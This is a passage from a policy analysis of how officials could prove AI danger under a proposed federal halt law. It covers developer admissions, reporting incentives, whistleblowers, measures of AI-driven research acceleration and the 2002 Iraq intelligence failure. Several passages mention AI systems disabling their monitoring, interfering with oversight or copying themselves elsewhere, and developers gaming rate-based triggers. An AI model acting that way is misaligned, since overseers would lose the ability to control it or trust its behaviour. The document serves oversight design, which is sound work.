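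An admission of this kind is evidence, and the developer can still dispute it. OpenAI, for example, could call witnesses to testify that its earlier statement was mistaken or overcautious. Normally, only a formal concession in the lawsuit would stop it from contesting the point. A statement counts as an admission only against the party that made it, so OpenAI's description of its own model would not be an admission by Anthropic about a similar one. If the government quotes only the alarming parts of a document, Rule 106 lets the developer introduce anything else that the court should in fairness consider with them.

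Judges and juries tend to believe admissions because people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they are true. This reasoning is weaker for AI companies, because describing a model as dangerously capable may also attract customers and investors. Developers can also be sincerely wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

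### The Critical label on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, Reuters reported. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous models. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities.

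The two statements support different conclusions. A developer that "cannot rule out" a danger may think it 2% likely or 60% likely. Where the government has the burden of proof, that statement mainly shows the need for more tests, although it could justify a short halt if the possible harm were large enough. In the September statement, the developer concluded that Astra had the ability, which would probably support a reasonable belief that it did.

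The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines the Critical cyber level by capability. A model reaches it, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework aims to prevent severe harm, which it describes as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the FRONTIER Act's minimum. But a model can meet the definition of the Critical level without being likely to cause such harm.

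The label therefore shows that Astra met a company rule. It is also strong evidence for the first two of the five claims an official has to establish: that a model can do the task, and that it can do it outside a test. The label makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that a serious cyberattack was unforeseeable. It does not show whether attackers could get past the released model's limits or how much damage they would do.

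The invented odds used earlier gave a 0.3% chance of catastrophe. If the label makes the first two claims certain, the chance rises to 0.6%. With $1 trillion at stake and a halt costing $100 million a day, that would justify a halt of about 60 days. But if the release limits halve the chance that safeguards fail, the chance of catastrophe falls back to 0.3%, which would justify about 30 days. A dispute over a Critical model would therefore be largely about its safeguards.

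OpenAI could argue that it would not have released Astra if it thought the limits were inadequate. The government could answer that the company had a commercial reason to consider them adequate. In court, OpenAI usually could not use its own press statements to prove that the safeguards work, because the rule on admissions covers only statements offered by the opposing side. It would have to present test results and a witness who could explain them.

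When a developer puts a model at its highest danger level, Congress could require the developer to give the government the underlying tests within days and show how its safeguards deal with the danger. This would work better than making that classification trigger a halt automatically. Developers would then have good reason to avoid using it, and they can rewrite their own frameworks whenever they like.

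### Why a developer might stay silent

A developer that reports a danger risks a halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 45-day halt would cost it $20 million a day, or $900 million, and that reporting an incident makes a halt 10 percentage points more likely. Reporting would then cost the developer $90 million on average. SB 53 caps the penalty for failing to report at $1 million, and the RAISE Act caps it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of silence as a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, so the total could reach $90 million after 90 days. Even then, staying silent would cost less on average unless the government was certain to find out.

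Companies also worry about lawsuits, their reputation and employees who might talk, so the real balance of incentives is less lopsided. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach even though neither state law seems to have required it to. But the company had already faced weeks of public criticism over Hugging Face, and one under less scrutiny might have kept quiet.

Overstatement can distort the evidence too. A developer might exaggerate a model's power to impress investors, or report every minor fault to avoid blame for omitting one. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers exaggeration as well as concealment. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect most predictions that turn out wrong.

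### What chemical companies reported

American chemical companies have had a broader duty to report since 1977. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act applies when a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a "substantial risk" of injury to health or the environment. The company must tell the EPA immediately, unless it knows the agency already has the information. EPA guidance allows 30 days in most cases and tells companies not to wait for conclusive proof.

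The duty covers evidence of risk, so a company may have to report a worrying animal study even if the chemical has never made a person ill. An equivalent AI law would cover a laboratory test showing that a model could guide a novice through making a deadly virus. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act counts such a result as an incident.

Many companies did not comply. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties, capped at $1 million per company, to those that searched their files and handed over studies they should have reported. More than 120 companies signed up and turned over more than 10,000 studies and reports.

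The best-known violation case concerned PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. The EPA accused DuPont of withholding 1981 evidence that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and later evidence that the chemical had contaminated local drinking water. The agency got the evidence about the pregnancy two decades later, from a lawyer who was suing the company. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting that it had broken the law.

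Even prompt reports are useless if nobody reads them. The Intercept reported in 2021 that the EPA had received at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports since the start of 2019 but published only one, and that the agency's own staff had trouble finding the rest. Services Australia had a similar problem on a smaller scale. An AI reporting law needs a staffed office that reads each report on the day it arrives and can reach the officials who would issue a halt order.

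The 1991 programme suggests that companies disclose far more when the penalty for doing so is small and predictable. The US Federal Aviation Administration relies on the same idea. It does not punish pilots on the basis of the confidential reports they send to NASA, unless those reports concern accidents or crimes.

A halt law could waive fines for developers that report promptly, and let officials choose a narrower order when the developer has already contained the problem. It cannot promise that a report will never lead to a halt, because its purpose is to stop dangerous models. The law could also keep early reports out of private lawsuits, but people harmed by a model might then lose evidence they need, so a legislature should limit this protection to the report itself and leave the underlying logs available.

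### What the law protects insiders from

Employees can disclose some of what their employers leave out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

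An employee who sues over retaliation has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that their report contributed to the retaliation. The developer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can temporarily block the retaliation on reasonable cause, and has to consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

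The main weakness of the special protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who comes across a hidden test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, as CSIS notes, though New York's general employment law may help.

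A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Obernolte and Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

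Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms that month. SB 53 prohibits contracts that prevent employees from making the reports it protects, and the federal bill would not let workers sign away its protections.

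Federal law protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to the government, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law, so an employee who hands over its test results might fall outside that protection. The government can reduce this risk by sending her a subpoena, since a private contract does not excuse a witness from answering one.

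These laws protect employees who make reasonable mistakes. Under SB 53 an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so a protected report may still be false.

### Jacob Coxon and testimony about the future

NDTV reported that in September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned before his equity vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. Giving up the equity is evidence that he believed the warning, but not that the warning was correct.

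His warning is a prediction. The word "could" gives no probability, and the warning as reported identifies neither a model nor a date. On its own, it would not supply the details the FRONTIER Act requires in a provisional order.

Coxon might still be a valuable witness about what he saw at Anthropic. Officials could ask which tests alarmed him, who decided to continue after them and where the company keeps the results. If he said he had watched a model disable its monitoring on a particular day, that would be first-hand evidence that officials could check.

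Courts make the same distinction. An ordinary witness may testify only about matters within her personal knowledge, and may give opinions based on what she perceived. To testify that AI will probably escape human control, a witness must qualify as an expert under Rule 702. Years at a frontier developer might give Coxon the expertise, but the government would still have trouble showing that anyone has a reliable method for predicting human extinction. An agency could still consider the opinion, but it would have to justify giving it much weight.

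The former employee's public warning is not an admission by Anthropic, since he made it after he resigned. An email he sent to a manager while he worked there, saying that a particular safeguard had failed, probably would be an admission if safeguards were part of his job. Officials should therefore ask departing employees what they wrote while employed as well as what they think now.

Officials should also consider which insiders speak publicly. The most worried employees are the most likely to resign and give interviews, while those who stay have salaries and shares to protect, so neither group is a fair sample of what insiders believe. A confidential survey of a developer's safety staff would be better evidence of general opinion, though still only of opinion. If an insider predicts runaway progress, officials can compare the insider's claims with published measurements, such as Anthropic's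 figures for the share of its research that its models lead.

### Checking an insider's story

Police face a similar problem with tips. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), an anonymous letter accused a married couple of dealing drugs and predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and the husband would fly down to drive the car back. Officers confirmed most of the journey, although the letter was wrong about how the wife would return. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the letter, combined with what officers had confirmed, established probable cause, because someone who knew the couple's travel plans probably also knew about their crimes.

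The details that officials confirm have to bear on the danger. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said a young man in a plaid shirt at a Miami bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him there with one, but the Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. The accurate description showed only that the caller had seen him, not that the caller knew about the gun. Similarly, an AI insider who correctly names a company's projects and managers has shown only that he works there. Officials need to confirm something closer to the danger, such as the log of the test he describes.

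The Court in *J.L.* left open whether a tip about a bomb would need to be as reliable as a tip about a gun. The cost-of-error rule suggests it would not, and the same reasoning would let an official act briefly on a thinly supported report about a very dangerous model. The official would still need to seek corroboration at once, and two insiders who heard the same story from one colleague would not corroborate each other.

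Erika Cheung's complaint about the blood-testing company Theranos shows how an insider's report can lead to an emergency finding. Cheung, who had worked in the company's laboratory, wrote to federal regulators in September 2015 about quality-control failures she had seen there. Inspectors examined the laboratory that autumn, and in January 2016 the regulators found that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety".

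The inspectors learned from Cheung's letter where to look, and they based the finding on what they saw and on the laboratory's own records. They could do this because federal law already gave them the right to inspect the laboratory. An AI law should give officials a similar right to enter a developer's premises and copy its logs, preferably before the developer learns of any complaint.

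## Measures and forecasts of runaway AI progress

The fear about runaway AI progress is that AI systems will speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which will speed it up again, until people can no longer follow what is happening. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It could begin without a break-in, a victim or a broken rule, so an inspector visiting an AI developer would have nothing to look for as definite as the laboratory failures that inspectors found at Theranos.

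Rapid progress is not one of the dangers listed in the FRONTIER Act, although California's recommendations include a cap on recursive self-improvement. To use the federal bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have to argue that the progress will lead to a model that evades control or causes one of the other listed harms. She would need evidence for four claims:

- progress is faster than it used to be;
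- AI is a large part of the reason;
- the acceleration is feeding itself and will not level off;
- people are losing the ability to oversee the work.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involved). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of this work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that no measured area had reached AL5.

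Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that having AI systems judge AI work is risky and that there is no standard method. Ratings that were consistently too high would inflate the figures for both months, so this bias could not easily explain the whole rise. A change in the rating model, or in how staff recorded their work, could explain more of it.

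OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The October rate varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Neither measure shows how fast AI is improving. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), because the work left to people would limit the pace. At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of the code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

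### The twofold yardstick

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, includes a threshold for the pace of AI progress. To meet it, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

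As late as September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The private version of its August risk report expressed less certainty than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but described a higher true figure as plausible.

METR, the nonprofit that tested Sol, then examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares the main estimates from Brinsa, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

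| Estimate | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, under other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

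If a statute set the line at exactly two, these small differences would decide the finding. By a rough calculation, METR's interval gives about a 40% chance that the true multiple is two or more, which falls short of a preponderance. The same data would prove a multiple of at least 1.5 by clear and convincing evidence. But the interval covers only statistical noise. The index could overstate progress because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also thinks further automation could make its estimate too low.

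The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). A statute that requires the pace to double would therefore have to specify whether AI alone must account for the doubling or whether other causes count too.

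Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. His concern is a reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but not from the official making the finding.

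On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, as quoted by Zinner, based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, the company had said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was only about that model.

The government could use the filing as an admission, but a company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to warn investors about every risk. Crossing the threshold is also an early warning, well short of a finding of catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, yet agreed that catastrophic risk from its models at that time was low.

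### Fast progress or runaway progress

AI progress can permanently double in speed without continuing to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the difference between a one-time speedup and continuing acceleration as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a feedback loop shows how much of an improvement comes back as further improvement.

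If a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to yield another 5%, the product is 0.5. The next rounds add 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and the total approaches 20%, twice the first improvement. If the product is 1.1, the rounds are 10%, 11%, 12.1%, and they keep growing until something outside the loop stops them. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loops were "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be strengthening. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so it cannot rule out that the loops were close to the critical value of 1.

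They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems might become very good at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without improving much at anything else. An official who saw only the benchmark scores could mistake this narrow improvement for runaway progress.

Researchers' own sense of their productivity is another possible measure, but experts disagree about how to convert it into a rate of AI progress. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that people must work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine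 times. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that employees would need to be about five times as productive to double the pace of AI progress, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implied about 40 times. Anthropic employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That gain would more than double the pace of progress under Redwood's conversion but fall far short of doubling it under Anthropic's. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

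Naam argues against imminent takeoff in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says that agents at OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's time horizons predict, and that the gap is growing. He uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not released comparable detail, so his evidence does not directly contradict METR's, but it does show why benchmark trends need checking against real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from late November, reports that this checking is getting harder.

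### Whether people can still follow

The fourth claim concerns oversight, for which few public figures exist. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a person.

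Those numbers show that people directly review very little, but not that they have lost control, since a bank's staff do not read every transaction either. Officials could get more useful evidence by having independent reviewers read a random sample of transcripts to estimate how often the automated monitors miss something serious. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether oversight keeps pace with automation, because capability benchmarks do not measure this.

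### What the experts expect

Forecasts of when AI might take over research or most other work range from next year to after 2100:

- Cotra calculates that simply extending the current acceleration implies superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year. She presents this as a naive extrapolation.
- A paper that 22 researchers published on 28 September 2026 cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame.
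- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, with superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027. That December its new model put full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047.

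Some of this spread comes from differences in the questions. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more than automating AI research. Its two expert figures imply roughly a 40% chance that AI will meet this definition by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20% chance that it won't do so before 2100.

Forecasters' records are a reason to doubt the later dates. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and subject experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its current median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Specialists who worry about rapid progress have underestimated it too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research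 had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A forecaster who underestimated AI's mathematics scores may still be right that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast by three years in eight months, which is a reason not to treat any one date as evidence. A paper with 22 signatures does not count as 22 independent forecasts if all the signatories are extending the same trend.

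### When qualified experts disagree

Disagreement among experts does not prevent a legal finding. At a trial, a judge may admit experts on both sides if their methods are reliable, and the judge or jury deciding the facts chooses between them. The judge can also appoint a neutral expert, as the trial court did with Arnold Brown in the asbestos case.

An agency has more freedom when experts disagree. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), opponents of a dam in Oregon relied on a memorandum in which two state biologists warned of greater harm to fish. The Army Corps of Engineers consulted other experts, who disagreed with the memorandum, and decided it did not need another environmental study. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision, holding that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a court would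 find the other side more persuasive.

The Secretary could therefore rely on METR over Naam, or on Naam over METR, if she explained why.

Structured expert elicitation would make that choice less arbitrary. Organisers ask each expert privately for a range of estimates, including on test questions whose answers the organisers already know. They give more weight to experts whose ranges prove accurate on the test questions, and record everyone's reasons. Scientists used this method to advise officials on Montserrat after a volcano began erupting there in 1995. The EPA used a version without the weighting to ask 12 specialists how many deaths cleaner air would prevent. Their answers suggested greater benefits, and much more uncertainty, than the agency's earlier estimates.

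The organisers of an expert panel could score experts on AI questions that resolve within months, such as how fast AI will progress on a fixed index next quarter. A good record on those questions would be some reason to trust an expert's view of runaway progress, but nobody can score forecasts of the runaway itself. The panel would also need to exist before an emergency, since recruiting and testing experts could take up most of the term of a 45-day provisional order.

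### Proof that arrives too late

Measurements of progress describe research that has already happened. Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing. A developer whose pace had doubled would make more than seven months' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

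*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models another delay, between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. Developers have to train, test and deploy a better model before it can help build the next one. During that interval, the feedback loop may already be strong enough to cause runaway progress, while the measured pace barely changes. By the time several benchmarks show the acceleration, the developer may have systems that can interfere with the monitoring or copy themselves elsewhere, and a halt may no longer work.

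This is the best argument for letting officials act on forecasts. The objection is that officials who needed only forecasts could declare an emergency at almost any time. If $1 trillion is at stake and a halt costs $10 billion, the cost-of-error rule requires a probability of only 1%. A panel's average would reach 1% if one member in 20 put the risk at 20% and everyone else put it at zero. In every recent year, at least one respected researcher has put the risk about that high.

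A legislature can reduce both problems by attaching milder measures to weaker evidence. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. A developer that crossed one would face incentives to move computing power and staff towards making the automation safer, or towards new uses of AI. A forecast could also justify closer inspection. OpenAI supports compulsory public reporting of self-improvement indicators, which would give officials a continuous record. A halt would still require both some observed acceleration and a forecast that it will continue.

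### A trigger written as a rate

Suppose a law allows a provisional order when a developer's models have improved at more than twice the baseline rate over the past six months, and AI is the main cause. If the baseline is 15 points a year on a fixed index, the trigger is a rise of more than 15 points in six months. The table assumes that random error typically moves each score by about two points in either direction. It shows how often the measured rise would cross the line, and what would happen if the law used a full year and 30 points instead.

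| True pace | Crosses the line, six-month test | Crosses the line, one-year test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4% | Almost never |
| 1.5 times | 9% | 0.4% |
| 2 times | 50% | 50% |
| 2.2 times | 70% | 86% |
| 3 times | 99.6% | Almost always |

The one-year test produces fewer errors than the shorter one. But a developer working at three times the baseline pace would make three years' worth of progress before the one-year test ended, compared with a year and a half under the shorter test.

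Better measurement would not prevent every wrong result. A developer improving at 28.5 points a year is at 1.9 times a baseline of 15 but just over twice a baseline of 14, so the choice of starting date could decide the case. A weak company that copied its rivals' methods might double its pace while posing little danger. The leading company might already answer nearly every benchmark question correctly, and so appear to slow down just as it sped up. A new data centre could also double the pace without any feedback from AI. The requirement that AI be the main cause is supposed to exclude that case, but applying it takes the expert judgment that a numerical trigger was meant to avoid.

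Developers could also game the test. They could leave out their best models, which could lower the estimate. METR's estimate was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 partly because it included unreleased models. Developers could also put little effort into elicitation, move research to an affiliate, or inflate older models' scores to raise the baseline. If the law used Anthropic's index instead, a company could describe AI-led work as mere collaboration.

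Officials could prevent some of this by fixing the baseline in advance and having outside testers examine every internal model above a certain size. They could also watch indicators that no single developer controls. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips. Demand from ordinary customers can also raise that price.

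With these safeguards, crossing the line would be a good reason to send in inspectors and require the developer to preserve its records, but not enough on its own to order a halt. For that, the Secretary should also have to find that the acceleration is likely to continue and that the developer can no longer show its monitoring works. She could test the monitoring within days by having outsiders plant harmless examples of forbidden behaviour among the agents' work and counting how many the monitors catch.

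## The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons and what it teaches

Officials can plant test cases among an American developer's agents, but not in a foreign laboratory that keeps them out or in a project whose existence the developer denies. There they would depend on secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages, satellite images and informants. The best-known failure of such evidence is the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which gave American intelligence agencies' joint view of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

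The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found that nearly all the estimate's main claims were false. A presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, known as the WMD Commission, investigated why the estimate was wrong. Most of the details below come from *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the commission's 2005 report.

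### Three weeks to write

Agencies normally take several months to produce a national estimate. On 9 September 2002, with Congress debating whether to go to war, Senator Richard Durbin asked for the Iraq estimate within three weeks. The agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. Their representatives settled the text in one long session. In the weeks just before it, a committee of nuclear specialists did not meet to discuss the main technical dispute, despite several attempts to arrange a meeting.

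The commission concluded that the rush did not substantially affect the judgments. But the deadline shows how little agencies may be able to check in a few weeks, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last only 45 days.

The table draws on the CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), which is the declassified summary, and on *Explaining Uncertainties*, a section of the Senate committee's 2004 report.

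| Claim | Stated confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had chemical weapons | High | It had destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991 |
| Iraq had biological weapons | High | It appeared to have destroyed its stock in 1991 and 1992 |
| Iraq had missiles that broke UN limits | High | True |
| Iraq had no nuclear weapon but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | It had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 |
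| When Saddam Hussein would use such weapons | Low | He had no significant stocks to use |

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to produce fuel for a bomb. The Energy Department, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be rocket bodies. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as tubes for a rocket that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996.

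The department's Oak Ridge laboratory found that the tubes could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. A centrifuge that Iraq had built before 1991 with German help could do four to five times as much enrichment work. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, more than any country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run.

The Army's rocket experts reassured the CIA that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. Those experts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

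Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and analysts called this a cover story. By Kaplow's measure, the tubes were very weak evidence of a centrifuge program, because a country making rockets was at least as likely to buy them as a country making centrifuges. All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts treated that as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way.

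The Energy Department dissented on the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other purchases and on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes. Neither agency accepted the other's main reason as sufficient, but the estimate counted both among the "most agencies" that supported the conclusion.

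### The mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was seeking asylum abroad. German intelligence interviewed him and refused to let American analysts question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which collected intelligence from human sources, passed on almost 100 reports from him. It did not try to check his reliability, because it considered that the analysts' job.

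One American official met Curveball before the war. In May 2000, a Pentagon employee on loan to the CIA came to check Curveball's claim that he had been exposed to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive. The official noticed that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none.

There was also physical evidence against his story. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories took in and out of one site. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive the satellites.

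The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources, but the other three had supplied one report each. In May 2002 the Pentagon had issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts used it again. Another source recanted in October 2003.

In autumn 2002 a representative of the foreign intelligence service told a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator, but added that the service would deny saying so. The officer's division argued in December that the CIA should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and her view prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claim at the United Nations on 5 February 2003 without hearing of these doubts. The division chief says he warned the CIA's director and deputy director before the speech, but both deny it.

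CIA interviewers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq at the supposed time of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports that May.

### The uranium claim

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about the deal. A former prime minister told him he knew of no such contract, but also described a 1999 meeting at which he thought an Iraqi delegation wanted to discuss uranium.

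In the body of the estimate, the agencies mentioned reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, but they left them out of the key judgments. The State Department's intelligence bureau called these claims "highly dubious" in an annex on page 84. The bureau was also the only agency to reject the wider conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It thought Iraq might be doing so but considered the evidence inadequate to support that conclusion.

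Documents describing an alleged uranium sale to Iraq reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The State Department soon warned that they might be fake, but the CIA did not examine them for months. On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. The International Atomic Energy Agency then examined the documents and immediately recognised them as forgeries. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

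A British review under Lord Butler nevertheless considered Britain's claim well founded, because Britain had other intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium from abroad after 1991.

### How the doubts disappeared

The commission uses "layering" to mean building one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. Suppose each of three judgments in a chain is 80% likely if the one before it is true. The last is then about 51% likely, but a reader who sees it alone may assume it is 80% likely.

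The chemical weapons estimate relied on a chain of inferences. Iraq had not accounted for all its old weapons, so analysts assumed that it still had some. They then interpreted truck movements at ammunition depots as shipments of chemical weapons, and concluded that Iraq had added much of its stock within the past year. A review after the war found that the movements were unrelated to chemical weapons.

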